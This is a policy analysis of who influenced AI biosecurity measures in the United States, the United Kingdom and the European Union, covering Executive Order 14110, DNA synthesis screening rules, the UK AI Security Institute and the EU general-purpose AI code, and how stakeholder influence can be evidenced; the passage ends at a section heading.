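# Who shapes AI biosecurity policy in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

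## Three policies, three groups of advisers, and how influence can be shown

AI biosecurity policy consists of government measures against the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to cause biological harm, whether deliberate or accidental. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each adopted such measures since 2023. American policy relies most on screening orders for synthetic DNA, British policy on government testing of AI models, and European policy on model providers managing their own risks. Companies, university scientists and biosecurity specialists advised all three governments, in ways ranging from open letters to salaried government jobs. It is much easier to find out that they took part than what they changed, because governments seldom record who suggested a clause.

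### Two routes to harm, and the order for DNA

CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the relevant AI tools into chatbots and biological design tools. Chatbots run on general-purpose AI models, and the fear is that someone with bad intentions and little training could use one to gather information and form a plan. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. The fear with these tools mostly concerns people who already have some skill, who could use them to design new pathogens or toxins, or altered ones that existing checks fail to recognise.

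The usual measure of a chatbot's danger is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. The findings so far are inconsistent. An open letter of June 2026, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), says that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but it calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". (FAI is the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.) In a 2025 trial, the research group Active Site had novices do real laboratory work instead of answering questions, and the chatbots gave them no clear uplift. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND then reviewed the participants' transcripts. According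 to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so missing hands-on knowledge was not the only obstacle. Later models may give better advice, so the trial's result is less reassuring than it seems.

Chatbots and design tools do not produce anything physical. Researchers who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a commercial provider, though some laboratories print their own with a benchtop synthesiser. Most orders serve ordinary research, but some viruses can be rebuilt entirely from their DNA or RNA, as CSET notes. Synthesis screening means checking orders and customers for signs of danger.

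Nucleic acid screening predates AI chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and dates the first screening software to the mid-2000s, when private bodies wrote it for companies to use voluntarily. Synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and the US health department published non-binding guidance a year later. Cheaper DNA would raise the risk even if AI did not advance, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists falling synthesis costs as a separate driver, alongside AI advice, AI-enabled design and laboratory automation. People who wanted screening therefore had their proposal ready long before AI gave governments a new reason to take it up, which makes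 it harder to show that a particular adviser put it into an AI policy.

### The three policies

The three measures differ in kind as well as content. The American one is a series of presidential acts, the British one is an institution, and the European one is a document that companies may sign.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Executive Order 14110, then the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) | AI Security Institute (UK AISI), until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute | Code of practice for general-purpose AI |
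| **Date** | October 2023; November 2026 | November 2023 | July 2025 |
| **Author** | The President, with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on screening | The UK government | 13 independent experts, for the European Commission |
| **Legal force** | The 2023 order is defunct; the 2026 policy is a condition of federal research money | None of its own; companies cooperate by agreement | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet binding duties in the AI Act |
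| **Whom it binds** | Recipients of federal life-science funding and, through them, their DNA suppliers; the 2023 order also covered developers of the largest AI models | No company | Companies that sign; the safety chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk |
| **What it asks on biology** | Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen; the 2023 order also required reports on AI models | Nothing by rule; the institute tests models for chemical and biological risk and tells developers what it finds | Assess and manage systemic risks, among them chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones |

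President Biden's 2023 executive order covered both AI models and the screening of DNA orders. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct, but its screening half had a successor. OSTP issued a screening framework in April 2024. President Trump's order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, credits it with verification and penalties that the 2024 version lacked. The policy still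 applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money, and NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market.

The UK's AI Security Institute has no comparable text to enforce. *Our Research Agenda* gives the institute three jobs: keeping officials informed, turning findings into shared protocols, and acting as an independent technical partner to AI companies.

In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties and the code gives companies a way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. For companies that sign the code's safety chapter, the first commitment is to a Safety and Security Framework, a written account of how they keep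 systemic risks acceptable (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause.

The emphases overlap more than the table suggests. Signatories of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that models should be evaluated throughout their life cycle. So the EU, like the UK, relies on tests, but European law makes the provider responsible for them, while in Britain a government team also tests models.

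### Four groups of stakeholders

Here, a stakeholder is a person or body outside the deciding office with an interest in the outcome or relevant expertise. Four groups matter, and each includes people who disagree with one another or want the same rule for different reasons.

AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI, develop general-purpose models. Synthesis companies, such as the American firms Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, make DNA and RNA to order or build the machines that do. The chief executives of Twist, Ansa, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed the June 2026 letter calling for mandatory screening. The rule would cost AI companies almost nothing, because synthesis companies would do the checking and keep the records. Synthesis companies that already screen pay for it and lose business to rivals that don't, so they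 have a commercial reason to want one rule for the whole market. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, which goes further than the government's funding condition. Hopkins (2026), a health-security lawyer, writes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that industry support is one source of the policy's momentum, and that one of the policy's dangers is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own benefit.

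AI companies do not form a bloc either. Meta's chief AI officer signed the letter on DNA, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list Meta among the code's 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It seems a company can favour controls on DNA and still be reluctant to accept controls on models.

Academic scientists are university and institute researchers in the life sciences and AI. Some build design tools, such as David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and directs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. Others work with pathogens, such as Alexander Bukreyev, who heads a laboratory of viral pathogenesis at the University of Texas Medical Branch. Limits on models and biological data would most affect Baker's field, while limits on experiments would most affect Bukreyev's. Both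 men signed the letter, perhaps because screening affects their fields only as customers. The virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, in a *Nature* article summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, want the rules on dual-use research (work that others could turn to harm) to take account of AI, while acknowledging that society benefits from the genetic modification of viruses. Consulting "scientists" can therefore mean consulting very different people. CSET raised this problem in 2023, when it asked whether officials carrying out the American order would hear from ordinary life scientists as well as from experts on AI and on weapons.

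Biosecurity specialists are people whose main work is preventing biological misuse, in a think tank, government laboratory, university centre or consultancy. Some also have explicit policy targets. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The specialists' funding complicates their independence. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of biosecurity groups, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Two officers of the OpenAI Foundation, a philanthropy with ties to OpenAI, signed the June letter alongside the specialists. These links do not make the specialists' advice a product of AI money, because the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises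 the US government, and other experts had recommended mandatory screening for many years before the 2023 order, according to CSET. Funding more likely affected which of the field's older ideas got staff, publicity and attention.

Some people also belong to more than one group, so a person's current employer is only a rough guide to the interests they bring. Demis Hassabis runs an AI company and holds a Nobel Prize for work on protein structure. James Diggans heads biosecurity policy at Twist and chairs the board of the industry consortium. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the European safety chapter describe themselves, in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

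### Four grades of evidence for influence

The weakest evidence of influence is that a stakeholder attended a meeting, sat on a panel or sent in a comment. Governments often advertise such participation. The European Commission says over 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, but most of them cannot have altered the passages on biology. Many took part because of other subjects. Communia, an association that campaigns on copyright and the public domain, keeps a copy of the form on which participants commented, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). The form let them choose among four working groups, one of which dealt with transparency and copyright. In the United States, the 2023 order, published in the Federal Register (2023), required the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult experts from private AI laboratories, academia and third-party evaluators, among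 others. The order shows that these experts were to be consulted, but not that they influenced the policy.

A final policy that resembles a stakeholder's earlier written proposal is better evidence of influence, but two comments on the American screening rules show its limits. In EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research body, urged regular updates to screening standards. A month later, in ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to write a process of continual updating into law. The policy of November 2026 provides for a review at least every four years. Either group might claim credit for the clause, but CSET had already asked in 2023 how the rules would keep up with technology, and technical rules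 commonly include regular review.

Even an exact match between a proposal and a rule can mislead. Suppose a think tank proposes in March that laboratories keep records of their DNA purchases for six years, and in September a ministry issues a rule with the same requirement. The think tank announces a success. But the ministry's lawyers had drafted the clause in January, copying the six-year period from an old rule on chemical purchases, and the think tank's staff had taken their number from the same old rule. The new rule would have been the same if the think tank had published nothing. A match is stronger evidence of influence when the wording is unusual, the proposal demonstrably came before the draft, and no earlier text contains the same idea.

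Credit from a drafter is stronger evidence still, provided that it is specific. The acknowledgments of the Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues name Ashish Jha as the author of key elements on biological detection and Beth Cameron as the author of key elements on attribution, and thank several others for "invaluable insights". Only the credit for authorship links a person to a particular part of the text. Executive orders carry no acknowledgments, so for government texts this kind of evidence has to come from interviews, speeches, testimony or the drafters' later writing. Drafters also have reasons to credit some helpers and omit others. For example, thanking a Nobel laureate reflects better on a report than thanking a lobbyist.

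The strongest evidence of influence shows that a policy changed in a way it otherwise would not have. For instance, a researcher might find that a clause was missing from one draft, that a stakeholder then proposed it, that a later draft included it, and that nobody else was pressing for it. A drafter's statement that the office had planned to do something else would also count. Researchers can make this sort of comparison for the EU's code because the EU published successive drafts, but the White House does not publish drafts of its orders.

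These grades measure only the influence that can be shown, and influence can occur without leaving evidence at every grade. For example, a phone call from a chief executive may change a clause that forty published comments did not change. The method therefore favours think tanks, whose job is to publish, over companies, which have other ways of reaching officials.

### What is not public

Private meetings between officials and stakeholders are the largest gap in the evidence in all three cases, and written comments are a smaller one. Participants commented on the European code through a form, and outsiders can read an answer only if the Commission or the participant releases it. In the United States, organisations such as EBRC chose to publish their comments, but others may have submitted as much without publishing it.

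The British record is the thinnest of the three. The institute states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research aims, and its research agenda omits details of its work on "dual-use science", which includes biology. It discloses that it hired technical staff from leading industry and academic laboratories, and that it works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security community. A scientist who joins the institute changes from a stakeholder into a decision-maker, so advice that would be a public comment in Washington or Brussels may reach the British government as a colleague's opinion, leaving no document to compare.

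## Executive Order 14110: who shaped its biological clauses

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its provisions on biology are in Section 4, on safety and security. That section requires developers of the largest AI models to report to the government, commissions two studies of AI and biological risk, and makes federal life-science money conditional on buying DNA from suppliers that screen. The text in the Federal Register names no outside adviser, so the evidence for where each clause came from is testimony, company promises, press reports and one hostile letter from a senator. These sources are much more helpful on some clauses than on others.

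### The duty to report on large models

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. The order defined such a model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked in many contexts, and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. Its first example was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

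Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any test they had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons, but the clause did not require them to run such tests.

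The duty applied to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. Commerce was to define the threshold, and until it did, the order set it at 10^26 operations in general and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biological design tools usually need far less computation than chatbots, so a threshold suited to chatbots would miss most of them. CSET noted that biological models would therefore get more oversight than general-purpose ones. The lower threshold fits the order's definition badly, because the definition covers models trained on broad data, which hardly describes a model trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences. Someone may have added the biological threshold to a scheme designed with chatbots in mind, but who did so is unknown.

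The list of dangers that companies had to report on more clearly resembles an earlier text, the voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House in July 2023. One commitment was to red-team their models, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, then cyber capabilities, the use of tools, self-replication, and finally societal harms such as bias. The order's list follows the same sequence, from biological weapons to software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but it omits chemical and radiological risks and societal harms. White House staff had negotiated the commitments with the companies, so the officials may simply have reused their own list. The companies probably contributed by having already promised to test for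 biological misuse, which made a duty to report the results a small additional requirement.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He based this on Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts. His testimony may have made officials more worried about biology, but it doesn't match any particular clause of the order. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for a licensing regime for developers of advanced AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", according to an October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The order contains no licensing scheme, as Clark wanted, but there is no sign that he persuaded anybody to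 leave it out.

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed White House officials that year on how chatbots could teach people to make dangerous viruses. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that he brought a box of test tubes whose contents could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. This demonstration could not measure uplift, because it did not test novices or compare the chatbot's help with what people can find on the internet. Officials may well have remembered it when drafting the order, but the visit shows only that Casagrande had access to them. His briefing, Amodei's testimony and the July commitments all dwelt on AI lowering the barrier to biological weapons, so it is impossible to credit the order's concern with non-experts to any one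 of them.

### Two studies, and whom the agencies had to ask

Section 4.4(a) ordered two studies. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, and how AI might help to counter them. The resulting report to the President had to cover which types of model posed a risk and recommend ways of overseeing their training, release and use. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions, for a study of AI and biosecurity. Neither study has a known outside proposer, but their inclusion can be explained without one, because agencies often commission studies and the Academies had already published a framework for judging the risks of synthetic biology in 2018.

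The clause on Homeland Security is more specific about consultation. It told the department to seek advice, as it saw fit, from experts on AI or CBRN weapons in academia, the Energy Department, AI companies and outside bodies that test models. That wording prompted CSET's question about ordinary life scientists. The clause could include those in academia, but only if they count as experts in AI or CBRN issues, which a researcher who uses protein models to study plant enzymes presumably doesn't. The department's report would still affect such a researcher, because it was to recommend limits on training and publishing models. CSET also asked whether officials would weigh the research benefits of access to government-owned biological data against the security concerns. Section 4.7 required agencies to review their data for anything that could help someone develop CBRN weapons.

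The list, which names AI companies, academics and model evaluators, also leaves out synthesis companies and civil society groups. The Department of Energy did have to consult civil society when building its own tools for testing models. The order did not require Homeland Security to publish its report or to name the people it had consulted.

The National Academies' study *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) lists twelve committee members, six of whom worked mainly at universities. The committee was co-chaired by Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist who studies tumour viruses and had sat on the government's biosecurity advisory board, and Lynda Stuart, the executive director of the Institute for Protein Design. Other members included Gigi Gronvall of the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, Jens Kuhn of a high-containment government laboratory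 at Fort Detrick, and Patrick Boyle, the chief scientific officer of Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that engineers cells for other businesses.

Two members worked for AI companies. Heidi Howard ran the CBRN evaluations of language models at Google DeepMind, and Ethan Jackson of Microsoft had been lead author of his company's response to the order on AI and biological threats. Gronvall had also spent several days in 2024 as an expert participant in research for OpenAI. So the committee included both the ordinary life scientists CSET was worried about and people whose employers the recommendations might affect. The National Academies, the Defense Department and the Army Research Office jointly paid for the work.

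The committee concentrated on biological design tools and largely set chatbots aside. Its National Academies report, published in March 2025, covered three kinds of misuse in order of difficulty. Existing tools could already design or redesign toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. They might predict some features related to an existing pathogen's virulence, but not reliably, because the data were too thin and the biology too complicated. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could be used to train one to do so. Someone with a harmful design would still have to make it in a laboratory, so the committee regarded the screening of synthesis orders as an important checkpoint.

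This assessment is less alarming than what Congress heard in 2023, but it is now somewhat dated. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported making working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) with genomes that an AI model had written. Bacteriophages cannot infect people, and designing a human pathogen is a different problem, but the committee had suggested that a model able to generate new viruses predictably should prompt a review of the weapons risk.

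That suggestion was part of what the committee called an "if-then" strategy. The Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute would watch which biological datasets became available and which capabilities followed, and certain developments would trigger an assessment. The committee treated data as the leading indicator, whereas the order's reporting duty relied on a compute threshold, which can miss a small model trained on unusually revealing data. The committee also urged federal agencies to create more biological datasets and make them public, while under section 4.7 they were to check what they were releasing. One member, writing in The Connected Ideas Project, summed up the findings as "neither so dire nor so utopian" as the public debate. Academic scientists influenced this report far more than they appear to have influenced the order, which Biden had already signed.

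### The condition on federal research money

Section 4.4(b), the clause with the longest history, gave OSTP 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders, with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and methods for checking customers. Within another 180 days, every agency that funds life-science research had to require its grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening systems and report on them every year.

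Biosecurity specialists had wanted a measure like this for decades, and the health department had updated its voluntary guidance in 2023. In 2017 researchers in the United States and Canada revealed that they had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA, and people immediately asked whether smallpox could be rebuilt the same way. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* (2023) reports that the industry's own screening consortium is thought to represent only about 80 per cent of the market.

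The specialists' influence on this clause is therefore plausible, but it is hard to credit to any one organisation because everybody in the field had asked for screening. A report can also match the order without having influenced it. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order, NTI launched a report in London on AI and the life sciences that called for better screening of DNA orders. Jaime Yassif, an NTI vice president, said at the launch that she was encouraged by the order. The report came out too late to have shaped the text, although NTI's earlier work might have.

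AI was the occasion for the clause, which justifies screening on the grounds that people could misuse synthetic nucleic acids and that AI could "substantially" increase this risk.

The specialists had asked for mandatory screening. The order adapted their idea to what a President can do without Congress, telling OSTP to "encourage" screening and attaching a screening condition to federal grants. As CSET pointed out, the condition does not cover a lone attacker who takes no federal money, and closing that gap would need legislation.

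Synthesis companies had a less visible role in the process. The order required OSTP to consult eight named officials, from the Secretary of State to the Director of National Intelligence, but did not require it to consult anyone outside government. NIST had to engage "industry and relevant stakeholders" on technical specifications and best practices. Both tasks had the same 180-day deadline, and CSET asked how the companies' advice could get into a framework that OSTP was writing at the same time.

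### What RAND wrote

RAND, a research organisation, has worked for the US government on security and domestic policy for more than 75 years. Its president, Jason Matheny, had served at OSTP and the National Security Council in the Biden White House, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked at both offices too. They knew the people who would write the order, and they made their views public well before it appeared. Matheny told the House intelligence committee that AI and synthetic biology were two significant threats to national security (*RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2023). A few days later he testified on AI before the Senate's homeland security committee (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, March 2023).

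Alstott appeared before a subcommittee of the same Senate committee on 19 September, alongside Gregory Allen and CSET's Dewey Murdick, the other witnesses listed in the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023). He wrote in his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), that existing models could already assist non-state actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

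RAND also advised the White House privately, though accounts differ on how much. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given officials "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out both accounts in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. He added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's assistance days before Biden signed the order.

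The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because initial recommendations can take the form of written drafts. In both, RAND supplied material for the order, and no one has shown as much for any other outside organisation. Neither account identifies a clause on biology. Section 4 also covers cloud computing, cybersecurity and the labelling of AI-generated images, so being "particularly involved" in it need not mean working on the biological clauses.

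Cruz went further and claimed that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. The texts can settle that much.

| Recommendation of September 2023 | Nearest text in section 4 | How close |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Require operators of large computing clusters to report them, secure them and check customers who run very large computations | Owners must report clusters; Commerce must propose rules for cloud providers with foreign customers | Partial: no duty to secure clusters, and customer checks cover only foreigners |
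| 2. Require developers to protect models from theft and leaks, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations must report how they protect their models | Same number, weaker duty |
| 3. Require independent assessments before training, during it and before release, and possibly hold back unsafe models | Developers must report the results of their own red-team tests | Weak: no independent assessor and no power to stop a release |
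| 4. Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | No equivalent | None |
| 5. Require sellers of synthetic genes and of synthesis machines to know their customers | OSTP's framework must include customer screening | Partial: it binds only through federal research money |
| 6. Require screening of genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, with a universal and continuously updated system | OSTP's framework must include sequence screening and ongoing identification of dangerous sequences | Partial: no set length and no universal system |

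Five of the six recommendations have some counterpart in section 4, but the order adopts none of them in full. Cruz's claim holds for the subjects covered but not for the substance, since the order usually calls for a report or sets a condition on grants where Alstott wanted a requirement.

Only the fifth and sixth recommendations are specifically about biology, and they are the weakest evidence for RAND's influence. The health department's guidance included customer checks and sequence screening long before Alstott testified. The one distinctive detail in his biological proposals, the length of 50 base pairs, does not appear in the order.

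The best evidence in the table that RAND influenced the order is the figure of 10^26 operations, because a shared number is more specific than a shared idea. Alstott used the figure in testimony six weeks before the order. He described it as several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system, which meant that the rule would not affect any existing model. But if RAND was already helping with drafts in September, Alstott may have taken the number from the White House, or both may have taken it from discussions among specialists. The match shows that Alstott and the White House were part of the same discussions. His testimony has no separate threshold for models trained on biological data, so it is not evidence that the order's 10^23 threshold for those models came from RAND either.

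In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said the proposal was not yet final. Licensing was probably the most ambitious policy that RAND's people asked for in 2023, but the order does not include it. If RAND had the "outsized role" that Cruz described, it either did not press the White House for licensing or failed to persuade it.

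### The money behind the advice

Much of the criticism of RAND concerns its funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Politico reported that the foundation had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a further $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Matheny could decide how to spend all of this money. In September he had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that oversees Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, had invested in Anthropic.

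Critics drew two different conclusions from these links. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on speculative catastrophes would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest for Open Philanthropy to fund fellows in congressional offices that were working on AI law. Cruz made a partisan version of the same case, alleging that RAND and its allies in the industry were helping the administration control speech.

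RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. He said RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would help smaller rivals. Several AI experts disputed that argument.

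The order allows a partial test of these complaints. It has no licensing requirement, so Raji's fear about entrenchment did not come true in that form. Its guiding principles also cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, so catastrophic risk did not push out everything else. The clause on DNA screening, the most consequential one for biologists, was part of a campaign that began before Open Philanthropy or Anthropic existed. The grants could have bought staff, time and access for people who already agreed with the foundation. That would be real influence, but it would show up in who was available to help when the White House wanted a draft, and hardly at all in the wording.

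Ben Buchanan, one of Biden's main advisers on AI, faced similar questions. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, reported that Matheny had hired him into the White House from CSET, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Buchanan replied that he had followed the law and ethics requirements and had answered only to Biden and senior White House officials. He added that Trump had used the same staffing law to hire AI experts. The article's main example of his work is the restriction on exporting advanced chips to China, and neither the accusation nor the reply concerns the biological clauses. CSET's funding is still relevant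 because its analysis is among the most useful commentaries on those clauses. CSET says it has complete discretion over its research, and a group speaking for the AI industry would have had little reason to ask its questions about life scientists and synthesis companies.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty and both compute thresholds. Commerce had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it. The National Academies' study, which the order had commissioned, continued because its contract was already running, and the committee published its advice about two months after the revocation. It addressed its main recommendation to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, which the new administration soon renamed. OSTP's screening framework was a separate document,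 so the revocation did not end it.

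## US rules on screening DNA orders, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the White House made the screening of DNA orders, until then voluntary, a condition of federal research money. In November 2026 it added government tests of whether suppliers' screening works. Synthesis companies, research bodies and advocacy groups made requests throughout, and some published theirs, which can be compared with the rules that followed.

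### What happens to an order

A customer sends a supplier the sequence it wants as a string of letters, one for each nucleotide (the units that make up DNA and RNA). The supplier's software compares the string with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms. Under the first stage of the 2024 framework, the software had to check every window of 200 nucleotides in an order, according to *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The databases covered two government lists, one of pathogens and toxins that laboratories need permission to hold and one of goods under export control.

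Officials call a match a "sequence of concern". A match does not prove that an order is dangerous, because harmful microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. The framework let suppliers exempt matches that posed no known risk. For the rest, they had to check whether the customer was legitimate, and if doubts remained, they were supposed to report the order to the authorities. Suppliers also keep records so that investigators can trace who bought what.

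Software does the first comparison cheaply, but people have to resolve the doubtful cases. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, that a near-match "sucks up the time and energy of a highly-paid employee". The price of DNA keeps falling while the cost of this review stays roughly fixed, so screening takes a growing share of a supplier's revenue. A supplier that skips it can undercut the others. Gronvall therefore wanted everyone with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, which would make screening a commercial advantage.

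Short DNA sequences are the hardest to screen because they are more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance. A high minimum length for screening reduces false alarms but leaves shorter fragments unscreened. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a harmless 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long, delivered to a house in London. Many suppliers did not screen such short pieces at the time. US rules have since lowered the minimum length to 50 letters.

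### Voluntary rules, 2001 to 2023

DNA synthesis companies began screening orders before any government asked them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, an American supplier called Blue Heron Biotech tested a program that compared orders with the genomes of controlled pathogens without sending customers' designs to an outside database. In 2004 Congress made the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a crime. Seven suppliers formed a consortium in 2006, partly to prevent misuse and partly, as Epstein and colleagues recount, to lobby for sensible and well-defined regulation. The industry has long supported regulation, partly to influence how officials write it.

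Most of the ideas in today's policy date from the mid-2000s. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that suppliers screen all orders, that the government license synthesis machines, and that a clearinghouse investigate matches and look for related orders at other suppliers. In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended mandatory common standards for screening, record-keeping and customer checks, and advised the government to tie federal funding to the use of compliant suppliers. A government working group formed in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, because officials could update it more easily than a law and would not have to set up a regulator.

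Suppliers also disagreed about how much to spend on screening. In 2008 an association founded by German firms circulated a draft code under which human experts would examine each doubtful match. In the summer of 2009 two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list that they would keep updating. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two firms withdrew the plan within months. On 19 November 2009 they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which had its own screening protocol.

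The health department (HHS) posted its draft guidance eight days later. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) reports that the draft received 22 responses during a 60-day comment period, and that the American Association for the Advancement of Science hosted a meeting to gather further views. The final version recommended checks on customers and on sequences from the controlled lists. Companies were writing their protocol while officials were writing the guidance, so it is hard to tell which group was following the other.

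By the 2020s the guidance was out of date because it concentrated on whole genomes of listed pathogens. People could assemble a genome from fragments, and some dangerous sequences belonged to no listed pathogen. HHS's 2023 revision addressed users as well as suppliers but was still voluntary.

### The 2024 framework

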